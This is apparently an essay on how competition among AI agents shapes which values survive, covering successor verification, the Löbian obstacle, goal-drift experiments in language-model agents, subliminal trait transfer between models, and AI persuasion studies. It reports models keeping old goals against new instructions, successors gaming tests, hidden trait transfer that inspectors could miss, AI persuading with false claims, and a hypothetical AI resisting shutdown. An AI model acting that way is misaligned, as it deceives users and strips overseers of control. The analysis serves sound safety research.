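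Another comment on Carlsmith's talk raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. Borders would not protect against it, so if an agent with few resources could trigger it, the others would have to prevent this everywhere. A Locust would gain no territory by triggering vacuum decay, but it might find the threat useful.

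Attackers may have the advantage at the start of the race. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours the side that attacks first and keeps the initiative. Kleitz is writing about rival states on Earth, which cannot retreat to distant galaxies and which depend on satellites that follow predictable paths. His recommendations include deterrence and arms control, because an attacker's advantage gives each side a reason to strike early.

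A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* says its author thinks that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm will probably gain a decisive advantage, unless advanced AI has already given someone such an advantage. A Dyson swarm is a large collection of structures around a star that capture its light. The commenter thinks construction could begin in only 10 to 35 years.

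*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how a friendly side could miss this stage. Police forces, companies or governments might control the defensive AI systems and have no mandate to settle space. If a hostile AI expanded there first, it could gain resources that the defenders on Earth couldn't match. The Eudaimonians would then lose because they never launched their probes, even though those probes could have been almost as fast as the Locusts'.

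## Can agents keep their values while they change themselves and build successors?

A Eudaimonian probe is useful to its makers only if the machines that reach the last galaxy still want to fill it with happy lives. The makers therefore have to check the values of each new generation of machines, which takes time and resources that a rival that cares less about its successors' values can put into growth.

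The writer who in 2022 gave continued competition a probability of more than 30% did so mainly because of this burden. Patience and self-control don't remove it. Suppose Firm B's founders want malaria cured, while Firm A's founders will accept any competent person in charge. Firm B's founders must check whether every board candidate shares their goal, and they may turn down the best manager because they doubt her sincerity. Firm A's founders can hire her immediately.

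The same trade-off arises when an agent changes without being replaced. Some people give money away while young because they fear they will later stop wanting to. Some religious people avoid subjects that might weaken their faith. Both groups protect their values but give up chances to gain wealth or knowledge. States take a similar risk when they found colonies, which may break away. Many did, but some of those became very influential and made their parent countries more influential too.

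In the 2022 argument, an agent is "autopoietic", from the Greek for self-making, if its actions tend to increase the number and influence of agents similar to it, whatever its goals are. An AI that wants paperclips and builds a million more AIs that want paperclips is autopoietic, and so is a Locust. But agents can define "similar" strictly or loosely. One agent may insist that its successors share its values exactly, while another accepts any successor that holds power. The second agent's goal is still consistent, and it is easier to achieve.

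### A careful line and a reckless line

Suppose careful agents grow by 8% a generation and keep their values in 99.9% of their successors. Reckless agents skip most of the checks, so they grow by 10% and keep their values in only 97%. Each line starts with one founder. After *t* generations, the founder's values survive in

(growth factor × fraction kept)^*t*

descendants, if we ignore the few that drift away and later drift back.

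After 100 generations, the careful founder has about 1,990 descendants that share its values. The reckless founder has about 13,780 descendants, but only about 655 of them share its values. The two lines started at the same size, and the careful line is now about 14% as large as the whole reckless line. However, it is about three times as large as the part of the reckless line that kept its founder's values.

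Both founders may think they chose well. The careful one wanted its own values to prosper, and checking its successors served that aim better than hurrying would have. The reckless one wanted powerful descendants, and it has seven times as many as the careful one. Indifference to what successors want has spread. The 13,000 or so reckless descendants whose values drifted may now care about opera, paperclips or happy lives, and they have little in common except that they don't check what their successors want.

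This result depends on enough of the reckless agents staying careless as their values drift. If one in ten of those whose values drift becomes careful about its new values, the reckless population still grows by 9.7% a generation, compared with 8% for the careful line. If more than about six in ten do, the reckless population grows more slowly than the careful one. Carelessness itself must therefore meet Lewontin's inheritance condition, passing from one generation to the next even as other values change.

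### The best amount of checking

An agent devoted to its own values need not be as careful as the careful line. Let *s* be the percentage points of growth that it spends on checking, and suppose the fraction of successors that turn out wrong is 0.03 × e^(−1.7*s*). With no checking this gives the reckless line's 3%, and with two points it gives the careful line's 0.1%. The number of faithful descendants then multiplies each generation by

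(1.10 − 0.01*s*) × (1 − 0.03e^(−1.7*s*)).

This is largest when *s* is about 1, because the first point spent on checking removes most of the errors and the second removes few.

| Points of growth spent on checking | Growth per generation | Successors that keep their values | Descendants after 100 generations | Descendants with the founder's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 97% | 13,780 | 655 |
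| 1 | 9% | 99.5% | 5,530 | 3,190 |
| 2 | 8% | 99.9% | 2,200 | 1,990 |

An agent that wants only its values to prosper should therefore spend one point and accept that about one successor in 180 will have different values. After 100 generations, 42% of its descendants will have different values. The best amount to spend depends on the curve, but some errors are worth tolerating whenever removing the last of them takes a lot of resources.

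According to the 2022 argument, selection will settle on an intermediate level of this kind of value stability, because checking successors less carefully leaves an agent with more descendants overall but fewer like itself. If selection favours less than perfect stability, agents that don't insist on faithful successors will have an advantage, and their imperfect successors will keep introducing new values for competition to act on.

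The appendix to the 2022 argument adds a conjecture, labelled pure speculation, that new territory rewards recklessness. The territory can be an unsettled region of space or a new kind of computer chip that nobody has learned to use well. Agents in old territory leave one successor each on average because resources are fixed, but in new territory they can leave many, and whoever moves first takes the most. Successors are also harder to check in new territory, because nobody knows how a new kind of mind will behave there.

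The figures above show when this could persuade even an agent that cares only about its own values. If haste raises the reckless line's growth above about 11.2% while the careful line stays at 8%, the reckless founder ends up with more faithful descendants as well as more descendants overall. At 12%, its faithful line grows by 8.6% a generation against the careful line's 7.9%. But if the unfamiliar setting also lowers the reckless line's fidelity from 97% to 95%, its faithful line grows by only 6.4%, and the careful founder ends up with more faithful descendants. Such an agent therefore has to weigh the faster growth that haste brings in new territory against the loss of fidelity there. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors want only has to consider growth.

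### Copies that correct one another

The careful line falls behind because checking slows its growth by two points in every generation. If passing on values faithfully took almost no resources, the line would lose almost nothing, and this would probably be the case for exact digital copies.

Imagine a machine that keeps three copies of its instructions. In each generation, any given instruction has a chance *p* of becoming corrupted in any one copy, and the machine then restores all three copies to whatever at least two of them contain. The repair fails only if two or three copies go wrong together, and the chance of that is at most

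3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3*p*².

If *p* is one in 1,000, three copies reduce the error rate to about three in a million per generation. Over 1,000 generations, the chance of corruption is 63% with a single copy, about 0.3% with three, and about one in 100,000 with five. Real error-correcting codes achieve the same protection with far less duplication.

Shulman expected such methods to make substantive mutations in his probes' instructions many orders of magnitude rarer than mutations in living things. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Voting among the copies doesn't help if a virus alters all three in the same way or if the original instructions contained the fault.

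Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman took the reasoning further in *AGI and Lock-in*, dated October 2022 on the website of the research group Forethought. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would make it possible to preserve detailed values and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. People have never managed this because they die, and because written constitutions leave their successors to decide what the words mean. A digital mind could be stored without loss. If a dispute arose about what the founders wanted, an institution could start up a stored copy of a mind that understood them and ask it. The institution could also compare its working systems with the originals and replace any that had changed.

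The simplest case is a machine that stores its goals in a file separate from the rest of its knowledge. The machine could learn and improve itself without limit, and it would need to protect only that file to keep its goals. If the goals aren't stored separately, the institution has to preserve whole minds, which takes more storage but relies on the same principle.

The essay's claim is about what would be technically feasible, mainly for an institution that no rival can overthrow. The claim doesn't cover whether such an institution could keep up with competitors. A mind restored from storage every morning will keep its values but forget what it learned the day before. If it keeps what it learned, it is no longer an exact copy.

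### Why a new design is harder to trust

An agent that has to compete will eventually want a successor that is better than itself. Majority voting can't help with that, because it detects differences between copies, and a better successor is supposed to differ from the agent. The agent has to work out which differences matter.

Suppose an AI is a neural network, a large web of numerical connections that training has adjusted to perform well. Training has left it wanting paperclips, and it now wants to design a faster version of itself for new hardware. It may understand how its connections produce that desire no better than a person understands how their brain cells produce a love of music. It has no goal file to copy. A designer could label one part of the new system "goals" and keep that part constant, but this wouldn't guarantee that the rest of the system still used that part in the same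 way.

Testing is a possible substitute, but the number of trials needed grows quickly. To be 95% confident that a new design goes wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000, an agent needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For one in a million, it needs about three million. In the voting machine, two extra copies were enough to reduce the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Trials are also informative only if they resemble the situations the successor will face, which is hardest to arrange when those situations are new. A clever successor may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

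Proof would avoid these problems, but it has its own limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only when it can prove the action serves its goal in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They called a design "tiling" if such agents can keep approving successors of the same kind, like identical tiles laid end to end.

Call the agent's rules of proof *T*. It would like to build a successor that searches longer and finds better plans, but also acts only on what it can prove in *T*. The agent can't examine every plan in advance, since a successor whose plans it could already find would be of little use. It needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. In other words, it must prove in *T*, for each claim φ that the successor might act on,

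if *T* proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out. A system such as *T* can prove that sentence only for claims φ that it can already prove. So the agent can vouch for exactly the conclusions it could have reached without the successor.

The agent can approve a successor that uses weaker rules, because *T* may be strong enough to prove that those rules are sound. But that successor faces the same problem, so a line of agents that wanted to become more capable would have to reason with weaker mathematics in each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored several ways round this obstacle but did not claim a complete solution.

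The obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof. An AI could instead act on strong evidence, as an employer does when hiring a manager without proof that they are honest. It would then accept a small chance of error in each generation, as the careful line does, and would have to decide how many resources to put into reducing it.

Critics of the 2022 argument pressed hardest on how many resources agents would need, in the long run, to make sure their successors share their values. One commenter imagined agents a thousand years after machines first surpass people, with the energy of whole stars to use. Checking a successor would take about a joule, and a hostile successor could do them enormous damage, so they would use ten times the energy needed and check everything twice. An AI that wanted paperclips might need great effort to work out how to build its first faithful successor, but it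 would then know how, and later ones would take almost none.

On that view, the careful line grows more slowly only while it learns how to check, so competition would favour indifference for a while and then stop. If the line grows at 8% for ten generations while it learns, and afterwards at 10% with perfect fidelity, it ends with about 45% of everything, compared with an eighth after 100 generations at 8%.

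The writer replied that verification may get harder as minds become more capable. A vastly capable machine could surely verify a mind of human ability in five minutes, but it would want to build one more capable than itself, and verifying that mind might take as much effort as ever. There might be no general method that works for each new design. I find the writer's view more plausible while designs are improving quickly, and the commenter's more plausible once they stop improving, because agents could then use exact copies. But even a temporary advantage for indifference could decide who holds most resources when the improvement ends.

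### Goal drift in language-model agents

Experiments can test a small-scale version of deferral, in which an AI system should return to its assigned goal after a period of pursuing something else, though they can't yet test a thousand generations of self-improving machines. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. At the start of each run, the model was instructed to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal. Once the fund reached a target size, the model was supposed to notice, sell its high-emission shares and invest in cleaner companies.

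A model could fail by buying the wrong shares after the switch or by keeping the wrong ones it already had. Arike and colleagues scored each failure from 0 to 1 against a run in which the same model had pursued low emissions from the start. They tested four models with profit phases of different lengths, then gave each model ten trading quarters to change course.

Longer profit phases made all four models drift more. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, hardly drifting even after 64 quarters, when the record of the run had passed 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong shares after the switch. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right shares with new money but kept more of the old ones the longer the profit phase had lasted.

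In a harsher version, emails and news stories urged the models to keep pursuing profit after the switch. At the end, Arike and colleagues asked each model what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named something other than low emissions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

The models probably drifted because they imitated their earlier behaviour in the record. Replacing the profit phase with filler text of the same length produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions doesn't explain it. Replacing the model's past replies with nonsense did produce drift, which suggests that the models tended to continue whatever pattern they saw themselves following. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

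Newer models are better at keeping to their assigned goal on their own, but they can pick up drift from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reused the investment fund, with profit as the assigned goal and messages urging the models to cut emissions. Every model they tested except GPT-4o mini kept pursuing profit for 30 steps with only minor lapses. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund badly for 30 steps and had each newer model take over, with the full record and the original instructions unchanged.

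Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting in the same direction. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder test, GPT-4o mini first pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then failed to switch properly. GPT-5.1 was the only successor that always fully corrected the fund's holdings within ten steps. Most others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had.

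Menon and colleagues also edited a model's instructions halfway through its own run to give it a new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so their past behaviour predicted what they did next better than their new instructions did.

The results depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Each emergency-room experiment had only five runs.

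All of these goals came from written instructions, but training gives models other inclinations. Arike and colleagues found that emails appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty were the most effective at drawing models away from their assigned goals. Some of what the experiments count as drift may therefore be a model returning to its trained values, which would be a kind of stability. The experiments also show that copying a model exactly isn't enough to keep its behaviour the same. Each model's connections didn't change during its run, but its behaviour did because of the history it had to read.

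### Traits that pass from teacher to student

The connections also change when developers build a new model, and existing models already help build new ones. Developers often train a "student" model on text or predictions from a more capable "teacher", a method called distillation. They also use language models to judge a student's answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) describe this use of judges as one of two methods now used for much of the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

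In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells the teacher that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter then trains the student, a copy of the original model, on the remaining replies, leaving out the instruction about cats. The student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

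If this is common, an inspector checking a successor could read every line of its training data and find nothing wrong. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They trained students with LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original connections unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its "rank". They used Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead.

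The result also depended on the instructions. The rank-32 student had trained with standard instructions that called it Qwen. It mentioned wolves in 19.9% of its answers when the instructions called it ChatGPT instead, and in 12.9% when it had no instructions.

More recent work contradicts part of this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, even when they trained all of its connections. They also tested whether the teacher and student need to be the same model. For each pair, they trained many students under different settings and counted a success when a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students had all learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

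| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting connections, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting connections and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

None of the shared features was necessary for transfer, but transfer was far weaker without them. This helps to explain a negative result in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which tested three animals in each direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models. An effect that appears in only one student in seven, and is small when it appears, is easy to miss in six tests. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured dogs named dogs in 5.2% of answers, down from 10.1% before training.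 With a Qwen teacher and an OLMo student, the figure rose only from 11.9% to 13.2%.

Tang and colleagues also found that passing on preferences and acquiring them are separate abilities. They compared versions of the same model from different stages of its early training. Some passed preferences on well but acquired them poorly, while others did the reverse. A trait could therefore pass easily from one model to its successor but hardly at all from that successor to the next.

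One model can pass a preference to another through scores alone. Kim and Choi had small student models write lists of invented words or numbers, while a judge that favoured one animal scored each list. The judge was a copy of the student's original model and wrote nothing that the student could see. Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin whose judge favoured a different animal, across 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two combinations failed a preliminary check. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preferences moved towards its judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount.

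The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animals that students named when asked directly often didn't change measurably. But Kim and Choi found that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive writing could also affect students' answers, and a developer would want to catch those traits.

A favourite animal is very different from a value that an agent would defend for a thousand generations, but these experiments bear on how faithfully a line of machines might preserve its values without anyone checking. Between near-identical models, traits can pass unintentionally from one generation to the next, which would help to preserve a founder's values and also any accidental change in them. When teacher and student differ in design, much less transfers, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family.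 An agent that redesigned its successors from scratch would have to put its values into them deliberately and spend resources checking that it had succeeded.

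## Which winning strategies cannot be copied?

Suppose Firm B's owners are patient, and everyone who succeeds them will also want malaria cured. They can still fall behind if a rival's best strategy works only for agents with the rival's values. Many of Christiano's eleven ways in which strategy-stealing could fail are of this kind, and a list in Carlsmith's talk overlaps with his. Failed alignment, divided attention, indifference to successors and growth-only rivals are four of the cases. The other main ones are these:

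| Strategy | Who can't match it | Proposer's view of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lying, cheating or stealing | Agents with moral limits on their means | Carlsmith: a worry against many rivals |
| Winning through suffering or tyranny | Agents that mind the suffering | Carlsmith: a scary risk |
| Endangering people | Agents that need people to survive | Christiano: extreme defences would probably work |
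| Spreading values that are easy to argue for | Agents with subtle values | Christiano: more important than human fragility |
| Threatening to destroy everything | Agents with the most to lose | Christiano: possibly serious, no strong view |
| Gambling with everyone's survival | Cautious agents | Christiano: probably minor at present |
| Uniting around an explicit goal | Agents whose values are hard to state | Christiano: probably minor |
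| Acting without reflection | Agents that stop to think | Carlsmith: no estimate |

### Forbidden and harmful means

Suppose two firms sell malaria drugs to hospitals, and officials give a tenth of all contracts to whichever firm bribes them. If only one firm bribes and the two split the remaining contracts equally, the firm that bribes gets 55 in every 100 and the other gets 45. If both reinvest their profits, the gap can widen every year, and deferral doesn't help a firm that won't bribe.

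An owner who cares only about how many patients live might pay the bribes, if the extra profit would later save more people than the corruption killed. An owner who thinks bribery is wrong whatever it achieves would still refuse. Carlsmith thinks limits like the second owner's are a disadvantage against many rivals, because a rival without the same scruples can benefit from them even if its values are otherwise ordinary.

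For the owner who weighs effects, much depends on how long the harm lasts. If the harm ends with the contest and the gains last a million years, the gains could outweigh almost any brief harm. Wei Dai suggested a case where this reasoning would fail because the harm grows with the gains. The most efficient way to gather resources might be to run vast numbers of suffering minds as workers. He added that a hostile AI might choose such a method because others would refuse to copy it, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

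The best reply is that an agent can often match a result without using the same means. If it won't use workers that suffer, it can look for others that do the job without suffering, and it loses only the difference in efficiency. But even a small difference matters if it affects growth every year. Suppose two agents start at the same size, and one uses a harmless method that grows at 4.9% a year while the other uses a harmful one that grows at 5%. The first is still 91% as large as the second after a century, but only 39% as large after a thousand years.

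Scruples can also bring in business, since people prefer to deal with partners who keep their word. Carlsmith doubts that we can tell from history how large this advantage is. Liberal economies have done well for about a hundred years, but that is a short time in which only a few political systems have been tried, and others that he would like much less may be more competitive.

### Protecting people

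Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If a parent hires a strong guard to watch over a sleeping child, the child doesn't need to be strong. In the same way, AI systems could compete on behalf of people who would be hopeless competitors themselves.

The child still gives an enemy something to attack. An AI that wants only paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. People couldn't make the same threat, because the AI wouldn't mind. Christiano points out that the AI may have other weaknesses, since it relies on complex infrastructure. He thinks the deeper difficulty is that "do what this person wants" is a simple instruction only while the person is there to ask. An AI with that instruction has to keep its user alive and able to think, while the paperclip AI doesn't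 have to protect anyone.

As a last resort, the AI could put people in cold storage and revive them after the contest. Christiano thinks this would work and that it will almost certainly never be necessary. Ordinary protection should take a falling share of resources. If keeping everyone safe takes 1% of an economy today, the same effort would take less than a hundredth of 1% after a century of 5% annual growth. But attackers would grow richer too, so the effort would probably have to increase.

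A rival might find it easier to change a user's mind than to kill him. If his AI does whatever he wants, anyone who can manipulate him controls the AI. He could defend himself by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings. Christiano suspects that people would accept physical isolation from danger more readily than isolation from one another.

### Values that spread by argument

Manipulation could work against people with any values. Christiano separately worries that some values may be easier to spread than others. Perhaps it is easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to pursue something subtler. People who hold the simple value could then gain support by converting others, which people who hold the subtle one could not do.

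He considers this more important than human fragility because it could matter before anyone builds very powerful AI. He has mixed feelings about it, since he approves of many of the ways argument changes people's values. But if a brute-force search turned up an argument that could make someone want a complex universe, he wouldn't conclude that the change was fine.

AI systems are already very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions and spent about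 eight hours preparing.

The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds.

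The debaters could study the winning strategy but were too slow to carry it out. But a group with different values could overcome this by using its own AI.

Honesty might be a more lasting handicap. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also largely unable to tell which claims were false. A persuader that refused to lie would therefore lose ground if it ran out of true things to say, but it might lose little if it had plenty, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

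In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Each participant could donate some of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Among people who answered the policy questions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A group that gained followers this way might have to keep persuading them.

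On each issue, the human and AI persuaders argued for the same position, so the experiments compare persuaders and don't show that some values spread more easily than others. The AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across issues, but that measures how much better it argued than people did. A test of Christiano's worry would need to have equally able persuaders promote opposing values and compare how much support each gained. Opinions about UK policy are also often about means, and people with the same ultimate values can disagree about means.

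If every group has an equally persuasive AI, the advantage may cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build the best systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for. If the companies rejected a group's cause, that group couldn't copy its rivals' campaigns, even if its values would be just as easy to spread.

### Threats and gambles

Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless the two sides split the future equally. If it carries out the threat, it loses the 1% of the future it would otherwise have had, while the majority loses 99%. The majority can't usefully copy this threat, because it would be risking its own 99% to gain the minority's 1%.

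One reply is that there is little to gain from threatening an agent known never to give in. This works only if the threatener doesn't simply want destruction and believes the agent won't give in. Christiano replies more generally that a majority doesn't have to match everything a minority does, because it can often just stop the minority.

Wei Dai described how an AI could exploit a rival that copies its beliefs. The AI could look for an uncertain claim that, if true, would make it likely to win a war. It would come to believe the claim strongly, wait for the rival to copy that belief, and then demand a very favourable deal. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the example, but repeated that he didn't have literal copying in mind.

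A commenter on Christiano's essay made the simpler objection that if two cowboys have equal reflexes, one who waits to see the other shoot will copy him too late. The commenter thought that a hidden group with only 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning today by striking first. Another commenter replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists. That is correct by the definition, but the majority can strike first only if it knows the hidden group exists, while the group already knows where to find the majority.

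An agent can also gain an advantage by risking everyone's survival. Suppose two agents each hold half of all resources, and either could use a technology that raises its share to 75% but has a 10% chance of destroying everything. An agent that places no value on what its rival does with resources would use the technology, because its expected share rises from 50% to 67.5%. A more generous agent, which thinks its rival's use of resources is 80% as good as its own, would refuse. It expects 90% of the best possible outcome without the technology (50% plus 80% of the other 50%), but only 85.5% with it. It has more to lose from destruction because it also values what its rival would do with the resources.

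Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a big problem, because he believes causing human extinction is much easier on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it than are risking it by accident, but he doesn't think the difference is large enough to make accidents the greater danger, though he notes that new technology could change this. When Wei Dai pointed out that some people might want everyone dead, for example to end suffering, Christiano agreed that agents who want an empty universe have a similar advantage.

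### Explicit goals and common institutions

Two AI systems with precisely stated goals might agree on a formula that combines their goals and then act as one agent. People who don't yet know what they want can't do that. If they jointly acquire resources, they need some way to govern them, such as a constitution or a board with voting rules. Unaligned AI systems that controlled 1% of resources could therefore form a very efficient coalition, while people with the other 99% failed to form coalitions that worked as well.

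Christiano thinks people have adequate ways to share control of flexible resources, and that better coordination gives the AI systems only a limited advantage. If it made their coalition 50% more productive in a one-time gain, their share of the total would rise from 1% to about 1.5%. If it let them grow faster every year, their share would keep rising. Wei Dai was less confident that groups with different preferences would learn to coordinate well, and cited Hanson's view that governance is hard.

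Institutions raise a related problem. If large groups work best when they pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks or quarterly sales, then organisations with measurable aims may outgrow those with vaguer ones, whatever their members want. Christiano worries about this less than about AI alignment, because he thinks institutions are currently much weaker than people in the ways that matter here. But he considers it a real problem and hopes similar methods will help align both AI and institutions.

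### Fallible users

Carlsmith's list includes agents that win because they don't stop to think. Suppose the fastest way to expand causes a lot of suffering. An agent that considered this might be appalled and choose another way, but a thoughtless agent with the same underlying values would go ahead. A commenter on his talk thought a race to launch space probes could put more reflective people at a serious disadvantage. The Eudaimonians could send orders after their probes, but this doesn't help an agent that would have objected to the launch itself.

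Wei Dai argues that people who rely on a well-behaved AI face this problem all the time. Safety researchers often want an AI to be corrigible, which means roughly that it lets its users correct it or switch it off. Such an AI has to respect its user's mistakes along with his wishes. If he doesn't realise that a certain harbour, reputation or slow-to-develop technology will be valuable, the AI will fail to secure it. A rival AI that plans directly for its own goal isn't held back by a user in this way. Wei Dai concludes that respecting a user's short-term preferences is in fundamental tension with competing successfully in the long run.

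Christiano answered that he had in mind requests like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company and its profits", rather than preferences such as wanting to start a car company. The AI would then use everything a rival AI could know about which resources are worth having. If the user expected the resources his rivals were collecting to be more useful than his own, his AI should copy them. Christiano also wants the AI to follow what the user would want on reflection, which can differ from what the user says.

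This makes the AI more competitive, but also gives it more room to act against the user's instructions. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and might then resist the user's attempt to switch it off. Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible, but thought we might want to make it corrigible anyway for safety.

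If so, the AI would sometimes give up an advantage because its user had made a mistake, and an unaligned rival would not. Neither estimated how often this would happen. The loss would be small if users only had to confirm broad aims, and much larger if success depended on thousands of fast decisions that no person could follow.

### Values that rivals can see

Deferral has a further weakness if rivals can tell what an agent wants. An agent that behaves exactly like a pure competitor may still do worse than one, because others respond to its values as well as its behaviour. Economists have studied this since Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari's work in 1992. In their approach, people act on their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material gains, such as money, that their holders make.

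Suppose two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. If they sell *Q* units in total, the price is 12 − *Q*. A seller who wants only profit does best to sell

(12 − the other's sales)/2.

If both sellers are like this, each sells 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose one of them values every sale at 3 on top of the price, perhaps because she loves to see her product in use, and her rival knows this. Her best amount is now (15 − his sales)/2, so she sells 6 and he sells 3. The price falls to 3, so she earns 18 and he earns 9.

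She makes more money than before, even though she no longer tries to maximise profit, because her rival knows she will sell a lot and sells less to keep the price from collapsing. If he doesn't know what she wants, he expects an ordinary competitor and keeps selling 4. Her enthusiasm then leads her to sell 5.5, which is too much when he hasn't cut back, so the price falls to 2.5 and she earns only 13.75.

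*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a similar result for almost every game in a broad class where players choose from a continuous range of actions. For almost any way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of the distortion helps that player if others can see it. A small distortion barely affects profit directly, because the player was already close to the best choice, but it can noticeably change what others do. If the enthusiastic seller valued each sale at 0.3 extra instead of 3, she would be about 0.02 worse off than an ordinary seller before her rival reacted, and 0.38 better off after he did.

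Whether a seller gains from being visibly aggressive or visibly kind depends on the market. If the sellers chose prices instead of quantities, and customers could switch between similar products, a seller would gain from a visible reluctance to undercut, because the rival could then charge more too. In earlier models, altruism, spite, fairness or overconfidence could be an advantage, depending on the game.

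A taste for sales can help each seller individually but leave both worse off when they share it. If both can develop this taste, neither gains by changing it when each values a sale at 2.4 extra. Each then sells 4.8 and earns 11.52, compared with 16 when both wanted only profit. A seller who went back to wanting only profit would earn even less, 10.24, because her rival would still sell aggressively. In a close variant of this market, Heifetz and colleagues show that selection leads the whole population to place some positive extra value on sales.

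However, in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, preferences for one's own material gain are stable in nearly all standard settings, provided that the population forms many separate groups. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) also found that self-interest wins if preferences are hidden and people meet at random.

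Whether restraint spreads depends on whether sellers meet at random. A restrained seller always sells 3, the amount that would be best for sellers if they all sold the same amount. Two restrained sellers who meet earn 18 each, but a restrained seller who meets an ordinary seller, who sells 4, earns 15. If a fraction *r* of a rare restrained seller's meetings are with other restrained sellers, she earns 15 + 3*r* on average. Ordinary sellers mostly meet one another and earn 16, so restraint spreads if *r* is above one third, even though nobody can see it. A milder form of restraint can spread with any *r* above zero.

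In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) proved more generally that a mixture of selfishness and morality is stable when preferences are hidden but similar people tend to meet. Morality here means doing what would be right if everyone did it. Their *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2019) concludes from the wider literature that pure self-interest wins only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. Copies of an AI system that dealt mainly with one another would not be a well-mixed population.

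### Commitments that expire

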